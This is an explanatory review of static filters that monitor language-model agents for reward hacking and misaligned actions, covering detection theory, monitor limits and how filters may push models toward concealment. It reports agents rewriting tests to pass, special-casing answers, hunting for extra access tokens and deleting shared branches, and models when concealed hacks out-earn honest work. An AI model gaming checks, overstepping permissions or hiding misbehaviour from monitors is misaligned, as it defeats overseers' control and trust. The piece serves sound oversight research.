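# Static filters for reward-hacked and misaligned language model outputs: detection, cost and the risk of concealment

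## What a static filter is and what it is meant to catch

Companies that deploy large language models often run a second program that checks the model's work and intervenes when something looks like cheating or misbehaviour. This program is a static filter if it stays fixed during use and nobody trains the model on its verdicts. Static filters matter most for agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps by running commands and editing files, usually with no person reading each step.

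The standard example of what a filter should catch comes from programming. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle set up as a small software project. One file, `solution.py`, holds some numbers and a target, and the model has to write an expression that reaches the target using each number exactly once. Another file, `test.py`, checks the answer. When OpenAI's o4-mini could not find a solution, it sometimes rewrote the check to always return True, so the test passed. About 1.2% of the roughly 15,600 passing attempts in the dataset were cheats.

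This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the measure used to judge a task without doing what the task's author wanted. The measure is called the proxy reward because it stands in for something harder to check. In the puzzle, the proxy reward is 1 if `test.py` returns True without an error, and the true reward is 1 if the expression reaches the target by the rules. A reward hack is any attempt with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The general principle is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

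Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, write the same idea for graded scores. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$, let $r^{\star}(x,y)$ be what the developers actually want and $\tilde{r}(x,y)$ what they measure. The proxy gap is

$$\Delta(x,y) = r^{\star}(x,y) - \tilde{r}(x,y),$$

and reward hacking occurs when optimisation moves the model towards outputs that maximise $\tilde{r}$ while $r^{\star}$ gets worse. That describes a trend over many outputs. A filter has a single transcript to judge, so it needs the case-by-case definition, and outside arithmetic it almost never has the true reward to hand. It has to infer a hack from signs.

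The signs can mislead. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) presents programming tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so a model can pass only by cheating. In one task, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 encountered a wrong assertion in a test for a Python machine-learning library. Its instructions told it to stop if it found a flawed test and, in capitals, not to modify the tests. It inverted the assertion and left a comment explaining why the original made no sense. The assertion was indeed wrong, because the researchers had planted the error, but the model had been forbidden to change it. A filter that checked only whether the resulting code was reasonable could easily have missed the violation.

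Newer models cheat in less visible ways. In *Truthgate*, a preprint from a small laboratory, Ghosh (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 on impossible tasks of the same design. The model passed 39 of 180, every time by special-casing, which means adding a branch to the program that returns the expected answer for the one input in the bad test. It never left an edited test behind, so a filter that checked only the test files would have caught none of the 39. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes changing the tests from tampering with the software that runs them, and also lists agents that search the web for the published fix. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that on hard problems, leading coding models tend to obtain the answer instead of deriving it.

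### Cheating, other misalignment and harmful requests

No sharp line separates reward hacking from behaviour that is unwanted for other reasons. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) counts hard-coded answers and rigged tests as reward hacking, but puts "heuristic solutions", such as a program that works for small inputs and returns zero for everything else, in a separate class of misaligned behaviour. This classification greatly affects the measured rate of reward hacking. On 145 clearly specified problems, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, hard-coded test cases in 2.1% of runs and wrote heuristic solutions in 20.7%. Google's Gemini agent sometimes deleted the test script after its correct solution had passed, apparently out of a trained habit of tidying up, so a rule that flags every change to the test files would wrongly flag those runs as reward hacking.

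Other misaligned outputs need not involve a score. One kind is deception, as when an agent reports a task as done and hides that it saw the tests fail. An agent can cheat without deceiving. In a pilot with a small open model, Ghosh found nine runs that looked like false claims of success when judged by the agent's actions alone, because the agent had edited a contradictory test and then declared the job finished. In all nine, the agent's report mentioned the edit.

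Static filters are also meant to catch actions outside the permitted scope. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's internal incident log. One agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Another, asked to "clean up old branches", deleted branches on a shared server, though the user may have meant only local ones. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour, in which the agent works on the user's problem but goes further than the user agreed to.

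Harmful answers that users request, such as help with making a weapon, are a separate problem. Users often get them with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the model's training to refuse. The best-documented production filters target these requests, not reward hacking or other misalignment. They include the system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) and its successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which uses less compute. Both were built to protect Claude models.

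Their engineering results carry over, namely how to chain a low-compute detector to a high-compute one, how much compute the pair adds, and how to limit false alarms on ordinary traffic. Their catch rates mostly don't, because dangerous instructions are usually recognisable from the text, whereas whether deleting a branch or editing a test is a violation depends on what the user allowed. Anthropic found this when it examined the overeager actions that its auto-mode filter had let through. In most of them, the filter had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether something the user said earlier amounted to consent. The adversary is also different, since in reward hacking the misbehaviour comes from the monitored model itself rather than from a person outside the system, as in a jailbreak.

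Auto mode is the closest thing to a well-documented production filter for misaligned actions. It lets Claude Code work without asking permission at each step and uses a classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) to decide which actions may go ahead. It would do little about the cheats described above. In the design Anthropic describes, edits to files inside the user's own project skip the classifier, so an agent could rewrite a test there without triggering it. Anthropic's reasoning is that the user can review these edits later through version control.

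### Where a detector can sit

Wang and colleagues group detectors by the stage of a model's lifecycle at which they operate, because a signal used in training behaves differently from one that is not.

Developers commonly act on a detector's readings during training by stopping the run or penalising the model. A typical reading is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have drifted from those of a reference copy. Once training responds to a reading, that reading becomes a target, and Goodhart's law applies to the detector as well as to the reward.

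Static filters belong at inference, when the finished model serves users or carries out tasks. The detector is frozen at this stage, and its results go to the operator or to the software around the agent instead of into training. Static filters have to be fast enough, and use little enough compute, to keep up with live traffic.

In an after-the-fact audit, investigators can take days and use very large amounts of computing to study a frozen model, for example to search its internal workings for a hidden objective. Wang and colleagues grade the methods in each setting by the access they need and the overhead they add.

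In the strict sense, a static filter is a detector whose parameters and threshold stay fixed while it monitors a deployed model, and whose verdicts do not train that model. Two of the five methods that the survey places at inference do not meet this definition because they depend on changing how the model learns. One trains the model to state in its reasoning when a cue has influenced it, and the other rewards it separately for confessing after a task.

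A static filter can be as simple as a list of forbidden words or as complex as a large language model with a fixed prompt. Developers replace their filters from time to time, but each version stays fixed while it runs. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the auto-mode classifier with synthetic cases. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

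### From transcript to trigger

A monitor is any system that reads a model's text, actions or internal states and scores them for misbehaviour, and a static filter is one kind of monitor. Its designers must first choose what it reads at inference. Anthropic's auto-mode classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands the agent proposes to run. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve a command, and removes the results of commands because they may contain planted instructions.

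Other filters read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text that many current models write before an answer or action. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that monitoring this text can work far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone. A filter can also bypass text and read activations, the numbers that a model's layers compute as it processes each word or word fragment. Such filters usually use a probe, a small classifier that takes those numbers as input. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a probe that reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.

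The filter then turns its input into a score. A hand-written rule gives only yes or no. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability with a standard formula. A language model acting as the filter can answer with a single word or reason before answering. Designers often combine these methods. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe checks all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which averages the probe's score with that of a small separate language model.

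The threshold is the score above which the filter reacts. Recall is the share of real misbehaviour that the filter flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. One common method is to fix the rate of false alarms first and accept the recall that results. The systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, for example, refuse 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. A filter that answers in words has no numeric threshold, so Anthropic adjusts its caution through its instructions. The first stage of auto mode is instructed to err towards blocking, and it flags 8.5% of harmless actions in real internal traffic. A second stage reasons about the flagged cases and brings this down to 0.4%. The trade-off is that the two stages together miss 17% of real overeager actions, though this figure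 rests on 52 cases and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

A filter's recall depends on the cases used to measure it. In a later study with 1,053 paid testers, the auto-mode classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands experimenters had planted, compared with 83% of real overeager actions in the earlier test. The classifier may have improved between the tests, but planted commands are also designed to be clearly dangerous, which real overeager actions often are not.

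How useful a flag is depends further on the base rate, which is how often the misbehaviour occurs in all the traffic. Ghosh's best filter, a language model acting as a judge, caught all 55 cheats in one study and flagged 5 of 202 honest runs, a false-positive rate of 2.5%. Suppose it watched 100,000 runs of which one in a thousand was a cheat. It would flag all 100 cheats along with some 2,500 honest runs, and only about one flag in 26 would be right. At the rate at which Sonnet 5.5 cheated on impossible tasks, more than nine flags in ten would be right. (The five flagged runs were not pure noise, either. In three of them the agent had bent its code to fit a test that was defective in the original benchmark.)

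A trigger is a score crossing the threshold, together with whatever follows. The filter may block the action, or discard the output and have the model produce another, which is called resampling. It may also escalate the case to a person or a stronger monitor, pause the agent, or write a log entry for someone to read later. Auto mode uses several of these in turn. When it blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and instructs it to find a safer path without trying to get around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, control passes to the user, or the process ends if no user is present. Logging alone doesn't change the agent's run, but an agent that is given reasons for a refusal learns something about the filter.

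### Free of pressure, yet at risk of concealment

Wang and colleagues make the strong claim that safeguards at inference, including detectors, operate "entirely free from the optimization pressure that drives Goodhart's law". Optimisation pressure is any process that makes a behaviour more common because it scores well. They argue that if a filter's verdicts are never used in training, the model cannot learn to evade them.

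A few paragraphs earlier, though, the same authors write that each of the three settings balances computing cost, access to information and "the risk of triggering further model obfuscation" differently. Obfuscation here means misbehaviour that continues in a form the monitor no longer recognises. A detector that exerts no pressure seems unlikely to trigger it.

Both statements can be true if the model learns to hide its hacking before the filter is applied. Wang and colleagues lean towards this view when they discuss reasoning text. They say ordinary reinforcement learning can teach a model to hack without mentioning it in its chain of thought. Concealment would then be a problem for the filter, but the filter would not have caused it. But the claim that the filter puts no pressure on the model is wrong if triggering the filter changes what the model does next, for instance because a blocked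 agent tries again until something gets through.

If concealment comes entirely from training, switching on a static filter should not change the number or kind of the model's attempts at misbehaviour. If triggers create pressure to conceal, the attempts should shift towards forms that the filter misses. Deciding between these two accounts requires evidence that includes the attempts the filter caught, because those that slip through are, by definition, all ones it missed.

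## Theory of detection: what a filter can infer from what it sees

A filter reads a record, such as a list of commands or a finished program, and its score has to indicate whether the record more likely came from an honest run or a hack. This is a hypothesis test, and the theory of such tests sets limits on every filter, however capable the model behind it.

### The likelihood ratio and the threshold

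Call whatever the filter reads the view, $v$. Let $P_1(v)$ be the probability that a hacked trajectory produces this view, and $P_0(v)$ the probability that an honest one does. The strength of the evidence for a hack is the likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda(v) = \frac{P_1(v)}{P_0(v)}.$$

The filter flags a run when $\Lambda(v)$ exceeds a threshold $k$. Recall is the probability that it flags a hack, and the false-positive rate is the probability that it flags an honest run. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule based on the same view can achieve higher recall at the same false-positive rate.

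Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate, as an invented example shows. Suppose 40% of hacks edit a test file, compared with 0.2% of honest runs. Another 30% of hacks leave a hard-coded answer in the program, compared with 3% of honest runs, and no run shows both signs. The edit has a likelihood ratio of 200 and the hard-coded answer has a ratio of 10. With the threshold at 100, the filter flags only edits, so its recall is 40% and its false-positive rate is 0.2%. With the threshold at 5, it flags both signs, so recall rises to 70% and the false-positive rate to 3.2%. The remaining 30% of hacks show neither sign, and any threshold low enough to catch them would also flag every honest run.

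How well the best possible filter can do depends on how much the two distributions overlap. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a single-author preprint, derives the answer for the case where a hack and an honest run are equally likely beforehand. The best rule is then to choose whichever explanation makes the view more probable, and it errs with probability

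$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1)\bigr).$$

Here TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P_0$ and $P_1$ assign to the same set of views. A filter can be perfect if the distance is 1 and can do no better than chance if it is 0. In the invented example the distance is 0.668, so even the best filter would misjudge about one run in six.

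Designers of real filters don't know $P_0$ and $P_1$. They estimate them from examples or rely on a language model's general sense of what cheating looks like, and they still face the trade-off between misses and false alarms. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 cases, with each instance of misbehaviour paired with a harmless counterpart for the same task. Models that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54. The correlation is only moderate, partly because it compares different models, some of which were worse than others on both measures, rather than one model at different thresholds. Changing the prompt also shifted the balance between the two errors. When monitors had to quote evidence for a flag, they missed fewer open safety violations but raised far more false alarms.

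Examples of past hacks can also give a poor estimate of $P_1$ for new ones. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to recognise insecure code. Its miss rate on such code fell from 59% to zero, with a false alarm rate of 3%, but it missed 86% of cases of specification gaming in code. Specification gaming is their term for exploiting loopholes in a task or its evaluation. When they trained the model on their full collection of examples, it missed 70% of unseen specification gaming, compared with 49% before training.

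### Why most flags can be wrong

The share of flags that are right depends on the base rate, $\pi$, as well as on recall and the false-positive rate. By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the odds of a hack by the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate:

$$\frac{P(\text{hack}\mid\text{flag})}{P(\text{honest}\mid\text{flag})} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false-positive rate}} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

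If a hypothetical filter has 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, a flag multiplies the odds that a trajectory is reward-hacked or misaligned by 900. The probability that a flag is correct still depends on the base rate. The results for 10 million trajectories at two base rates are as follows.

| | 1 hack in 10,000 | 1 hack in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks in the traffic | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Hacks caught | 900 | 9,000 |
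| Hacks missed | 100 | 1,000 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 9,990 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8% | 47% |

At the lower base rate, a reviewer would open about twelve flagged cases to find one hack. If the base rate rises tenfold, the number of false alarms barely changes, because nearly all the traffic is still honest, but almost half the flags are correct. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold has the same effect on the share of correct flags. Perfect recall would raise that share only from 8% to 9%. Operators who monitor for rare misbehaviour therefore work mainly on reducing false alarms, often by passing flagged cases to a second filter.

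The same arithmetic makes results on a benchmark look better than results in deployment. In a set like AutoMonitor-Bench, where half the cases are misbehaviour, 99.9% of this filter's flags would be right.

The base rate also affects where the threshold should be. If a missed hack costs an operator $c$ times as much as a false alarm, the operator should flag a run when

$$\Lambda(v) > \frac{1-\pi}{c\,\pi}.$$

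With $c = 100$, the best threshold is about 100 when one output in 10,000 is a hack, and about 10 when one in 1,000 is. A static filter keeps the same threshold while it runs, so if a new model produces hacks ten times as often as its predecessor, the filter will let through hacks that the operator would now prefer to stop.

Low base rates are hard to measure. Srivastava calculates that seeing at least one event of probability $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\eta$ takes $\ln(1/\eta)/\varepsilon$ independent trials. If a hack occurs once in 10,000 runs, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 30,000 runs. Estimating a filter's recall takes many more runs, which helps explain why researchers often test filters on planted or provoked misbehaviour.

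### What each level of access adds

A filter can improve without a cleverer scoring rule if it has more information about the model. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, black-box methods use only what the model outputs, grey-box methods also use its output probabilities, and white-box methods read its internal states. The selection below includes all five methods that the survey assigns to the inference stage, along with some from training and auditing for comparison.

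| Method | Stage | What it reads | Access | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a trusted model's behaviour | Inference | Distribution of actions | Black | Low |
| Separately rewarded confession | Inference | Self-report after the task | Black | Medium |
| Training to disclose cues | Inference | Reasoning text | Black | High |
| Comparison within a batch of trajectories | Inference | Clusters of actions | Black | High |
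| Probe on decomposed activations | Inference | Internal states during reasoning | White | High |
| KL divergence | Training | Output probabilities | Grey | Low |
| Energy loss | Training | Size of final-layer activations | White | Low |
| Mechanistic dissection | Audit | Individual neurons | White | Extreme |

A filter that needs access to the model's internals can take less computing than one that needs only transcripts. Measuring the size of the final layer's activations requires such access but adds almost no computing, since the model calculates them anyway. To compare a batch of trajectories, a language model has to read all the transcripts together. The survey rates the activation method's overhead as high, but that rating applies to a design that first passes the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks them down into features a person can interpret, and then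 applies a simple probe.

The survey's black-box category includes both monitors that read only outputs and actions and monitors that also read the chain of thought, but the difference matters for a filter. Outputs and actions can show that an agent opened a test file, while the chain of thought may show whether it did so to check a function's name or to copy the expected answers. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), which studies models that reuse the same layers several times per step, gives one reason why monitors without the chain of thought can be much weaker. In some of its examples, final answers became shorter or lost their explanations as the model looped more, which left these monitors with less evidence. The paper presents these examples as illustrations and doesn't treat them as signs of intentional concealment.

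Reasoning text helps a filter only under certain conditions. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines them for misaligned actions that a model cannot carry out without reasoning. They require that whenever the model succeeds at such an action, its chain of thought contains the incriminating reasoning in a form the monitor can read. One of the paper's measures, coverage, is therefore whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed for its output. The conditions do not cover actions the model can take without reasoning. An activation probe may still find evidence of those, because the model has internal states even when it writes no reasoning.

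### Runs that look the same

Suppose two agents submit an identical fix for a software bug. One worked it out, and the other found the published fix online after being told not to search. A filter that reads only the submitted code must give both the same score, so it will flag both or neither, even with a stronger model or a different threshold.

Wang and colleagues use the term equivalence class for behaviours that an evaluator scores alike, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument that earn the same reward. For a filter, let the view $v(\tau)$ be the part of a trajectory $\tau$ that it reads, and let $s$ be its scoring rule. If $v(\tau_1) = v(\tau_2)$, then $s(v(\tau_1)) = s(v(\tau_2))$ for every possible $s$, so only a different view can separate the two trajectories. In the example, the log of the agents' commands would separate them because it shows the search.

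When honest and hacked runs look similar but not identical, an operator may learn almost nothing from a single run, yet be able to judge from many runs whether the model cheats habitually. That judgment doesn't show which run to block. Srivastava proves that if one observation separates two hypotheses by a total variation distance of $d$, the error after $m$ independent observations is at least $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-d)^m$. With $d = 0.05$, the best possible error on one run is 47.5%. After 20 runs the lower bound is 18%, although the best achievable error may be higher. If honest and hacked runs look exactly alike, $d = 0$ and the error stays at 50% however many runs the operator collects.

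The same reasoning covers filters that receive a summary or an excerpt. Mutual information, $I(A;B)$, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let $Y$ be whether a run is a hack, $T$ the full record and $S$ a summary made from $T$ alone. The data-processing inequality, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, state for any function of the data, gives

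$$I(Y;S) \le I(Y;T).$$

A summary made from the record alone can discard evidence of a hack but cannot add any. A summariser that reruns the original tests, or compares the files with a clean copy, brings in new evidence, so the inequality no longer limits what it can report.

### How much reasoning text can add

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, put a ceiling on what a monitor can gain from reasoning text. In their notation $X$ is the prompt, $Z$ the chain of thought, $O$ the output and $Y$ the property the monitor is looking for, such as whether code cheats its tests. The gain $\delta$ is the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning, minus that of the best possible monitor that reads the prompt alone. They prove that

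$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\mid X)}.$$

The term under the root is the information the reasoning provides about the property beyond what the prompt provides. If it were 0.005 (in natural-logarithm units), reading the reasoning could raise accuracy by at most ten percentage points, and if it were zero, reading the reasoning could not help any monitor.

A chain of thought can predict the output well and still be useless in this sense. Anwar and colleagues split the information it carries about the output into two parts:

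$$\underbrace{I(O;Z\mid X)}_{\text{about the whole output}} = \underbrace{I(Y;Z\mid X)}_{\text{about the property}} + \underbrace{I(O;Z\mid Y,X)}_{\text{about everything else}}.$$

Suppose a model's reasoning describes the algorithm and data structures of the program it is about to write, but gives no hint that the program will contain a special case for one test input. The reasoning then carries much information about the rest of the program and none about whether it contains the special case. A task that forces the model to reason in writing therefore guarantees a link between the reasoning and the output, which is necessary for monitoring, but doesn't ensure that the reasoning will reveal a hack.

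The proof assumes that the property depends only on the prompt and the output. If so, an ideal monitor that already reads the output would gain nothing from the reasoning. In practice, the reason to read it must be that a hack is easier to recognise there, and Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves this advantage out. They also say it is unclear whether their model applies when the monitor looks for a property of the process that produced the output. One example is the agent that copied a published fix, whose output was the same as the honest agent's.

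The ceiling can also vary between models on the same task, because $\delta$ depends on the model that writes the reasoning. An operator who replaces the watched model and keeps the filter can't assume that the new model's reasoning will be as informative.

### Why a monitor with more access can do worse

The data-processing inequality concerns the information a record contains, whereas a real filter can use only what it manages to extract. Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with intercepted messages in code. In the ordinary sense, an encrypted message contains as much information as the plain text, since unlimited computing could decrypt it. To a reader who can't break the code it is worthless. They therefore define information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction rules that the observer is able to use:

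$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X),$$

where $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the lowest average prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, that any rule in $\mathcal{V}$ achieves without the input $X$ or with it. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. For a limited observer it behaves differently, and processing can increase it. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains why this doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality: processing creates no new information but can make existing information more usable. A small filter may thus do better with a good summary of a long transcript than with the transcript itself.

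More input should not worsen the best rule available to a filter, because the filter could ignore it. Xu and colleagues call this condition optional ignorance. It requires that for every prediction the observer can make, $\mathcal{V}$ contains a rule that makes that prediction whatever the input is. Many trained classifiers satisfy the condition, since setting some weights to zero makes them ignore an input. But training on limited data may not find the best rule, and the guarantee applies only to that rule. There is even less assurance for a language model with a fixed prompt, because telling it to disregard a persuasive passage doesn't guarantee that the passage has no effect.

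Anwar and colleagues break the shortfall of a real reasoning monitor into two sources. They show that its accuracy differs from the ideal by at most

$$\sqrt{2\,(\text{information gap} + \text{elicitation error})}.$$

The information gap measures how poorly the monitor predicts what the watched model will do after a given piece of reasoning. Elicitation error measures how poorly the monitor would judge the result even with a correct prediction, perhaps because the definition of a hack is vague or the monitor is too weak. A copy of the watched model, used as the monitor, has no information gap by construction, but it still has elicitation error. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models, which have little ability to hide messages in innocent-looking text. They cite monitors that were distracted by misleading justifications and monitors that followed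 planted instructions. By this reasoning, Anthropic's decision to withhold the agent's prose from its auto-mode classifier can be sensible, even though it discards information, if the prose would mislead the classifier more often than inform it.

Tests of real monitors show errors in both directions. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that language models reading chains of thought were systematically over-sensitive, often flagging harmless reasoning. Wang and colleagues report that autonomous auditing agents with white-box tools struggle to combine many small findings about a model's neurons into a correct account of its misbehaviour. Automated black-box attacks that write the beginning of the model's answer and let it continue often did better. These audits had no time pressure, but a filter that reads activations during inference must also turn many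 internal readings into one verdict.

### When no efficient filter exists

The strictest limits come from cryptography, which can leave evidence in a record that no one with a realistic amount of computing power can use. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prove that some models defeat every efficient filter that lacks access to their internals.

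Their main theorem concerns filters on users' prompts that run much faster than the model, as lightweight filters do, and let varied innocent prompts through. It assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are cryptographic puzzles that nobody can solve without a set amount of computing time. Under these assumptions, there is a model and a source of prompts that make it produce harmful outputs, and no filter of this kind can tell those prompts from innocent ones. Two further theorems extend the result to any filter whose running time grows at a manageable (polynomial) rate, but they require the model to cooperate with malicious users. Another theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts as well as reject them.

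The theorem on output filters is more relevant to reward hacking, where the harm lies in what the model produces. Ball and colleagues show that for every model there is a second model, with a similar running time, whose outputs are harmful by some standard. No efficient filter can distinguish those outputs from the first model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Neither the filter nor the model has access to the standard of harm while running. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the outputs contain the information that separates harmful from harmless, but the filter can use practically none of it.

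These proofs show that such models exist but don't estimate how often a real model would behave this way. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main theorem may be contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They cite the 2016 attack on Ethereum smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer digital money), in which the thief took more than $60 million. Their argument is a good reason not to promise that a filter will catch everything, but it isn't evidence about the recall of a particular filter on a particular model.

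The output theorem also does not cover the easy cases. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to determine. An agent that rewrites a test to return True is an easy case for any filter that sees the edit. For a hard case, Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. The harm may become clear only after someone carries out the plan.

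Ball and colleagues conclude that black-box access to a model will not suffice for safety. As a statement about guarantees for arbitrary models, this follows from the theorems. Activation probes fall outside them because they read the model's internals, but the theorems don't show that probes would succeed where other filters fail. Srivastava offers a conditional result in their favour. He considers models that misbehave on inputs rare in testing but common in use, and shows that black-box tests before release cannot reliably estimate the resulting risk. With access to internals and to samples from real use, an evaluator can estimate it to within $\varepsilon_R$, with a probability of failure of at most $\eta$, from

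$$m \ge \frac{18}{\gamma^{2}\varepsilon_R^{2}} \log\frac{12}{\eta}$$

samples, where $\gamma$ is the quality of the probe and equals 1 if the probe is perfect. For a probe with $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of one percentage point and 95% confidence, about 1.2 million samples are enough. The formula takes $\gamma$ as given. An operator would have to establish it on labelled examples of the misbehaviour, and the estimate would be wrong if the probe worked less well on the hacks that occur in use.

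## Theory of concealment: when a detection trigger creates pressure to hide

The theory of detection takes the model's behaviour as fixed. In practice, what follows a trigger can make concealed misbehaviour more common.

If a filter removes open hacks and misses concealed ones, most of the hacks that remain will be concealed, even if the filter doesn't change the model's behavior. The filter causes concealment only if the model produces more concealed hacks than it would without the filter. Telling these cases apart requires counting concealed hacks with and without the filter.

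A trigger could increase concealment through five routes. The last column of the table applies to a filter whose verdicts nobody uses to train, select or rebuild a model.

| Route | What happens after a trigger | Possible without feedback to developers or training? |
|---|---|---|
| Training penalty | Flagged runs lose reward, so training favours unflagged ones | No |
| Selection | Unflagged runs or model versions form the basis of the next model | No |
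| Retraining until alarms stop | Developers change or replace the model until it passes | No |
| Resampling | Software discards the output and draws another | Yes, in what reaches the user, though the model itself stays the same |
| Retrying | The agent sees the block and tries another way | Yes |

### A penalty in training

Suppose a developer subtracts a penalty $L$ from the reward of every training run that a filter flags. A hack earns $H$ before any penalty, honest work earns $h$, and hiding a hack costs $k$ in extra effort or lost performance. If the filter flags open hacks with probability $p_{\text{open}}$ and concealed ones with probability $p_{\text{hidden}}$, the average rewards are

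$$\text{open: } H - L\,p_{\text{open}}, \qquad \text{concealed: } H - L\,p_{\text{hidden}} - k, \qquad \text{honest: } h.$$

With the invented values $H=1$, $h=0.6$, $p_{\text{open}}=0.95$, $p_{\text{hidden}}=0.1$ and $k=0.05$, the best-paid behaviour depends on the size of the penalty.

| Penalty $L$ | Open hack | Concealed hack | Honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
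| 5 | −3.75 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded behaviour more frequent, so a penalty of 1 favours concealment whether or not the model intends to deceive. In this example, concealment earns the highest expected reward for every penalty between about 0.06 and 3.5. Above 3.5, even a 10% chance of a flag reduces expected reward by more than the hack adds.

That upper limit is $(H-k-h)/p_{\text{hidden}}$, and it depends heavily on the share of concealed hacks the filter flags. The penalty has to exceed 0.7 if the filter flags half of them and 35 if it flags 1%. If it flags none, no penalty makes honest work earn more than concealment. False alarms raise the penalty needed. If the filter also flags 5% of honest runs, honest work earns only 0.35 at $L=5$, so concealment again earns more, and the penalty has to exceed 7.

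A developer can change the other quantities too. If hiding reduced the reward by more than about 0.36, concealment would not be the highest-reward option at any penalty. Repairing the flaw that made the hack possible lowers $H$ for both open and concealed hacks. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay that cautiously supports some training against detectors, lists this repair first among its responses to detected misbehaviour.

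The payoffs don't account for how training finds a behaviour. Training can only reinforce concealed hacks that the model sometimes produces, so a model that never produces one might learn to work honestly even at $L=1$. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) saw a model learn to hack without making it obvious in its reasoning, but some experiments with stronger detectors have ended in honest behaviour.

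A static filter imposes no penalty in training, so $L=0$ and concealment cannot arise by this route. Zvi Mowshowitz's rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) is meant to prevent the same pressure. It says that developers should train only on a model's final output and never on the technique they use to find out how the model reached it. Training only on outputs still carries some risk because, according to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may also start to write safe-looking reasoning.

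Developers can also break the rule by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. It involved no deployed filter, but if the reward penalised reasoning that looked bad, a filter that later read the same model's reasoning would find less evidence. Redwood Research suggests changing only the reasoning in a sample of training runs to see whether the reward changes, a check that developers could automate.

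Training against one detector can also teach a model to evade a different filter, if both miss the same things. An operator might, for example, use a language model as the judge in training and then deploy a near-copy of it as a filter. The filter would be static, since its verdicts would not feed back into training, but the watched model would already have been trained to satisfy a nearly identical judge.

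### Selecting runs and model versions

Filtering can select for concealed hacks even without an explicit penalty. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 runs, 900 are honest, 80 are open hacks and 20 are concealed hacks. If a filter catches 95% of the open hacks and none of the concealed ones, one pass removes 76 runs and leaves 24 hacks, 20 of them concealed. The concealed share of hacks rises from one-fifth to five-sixths, but the number of concealed hacks stays at 20.

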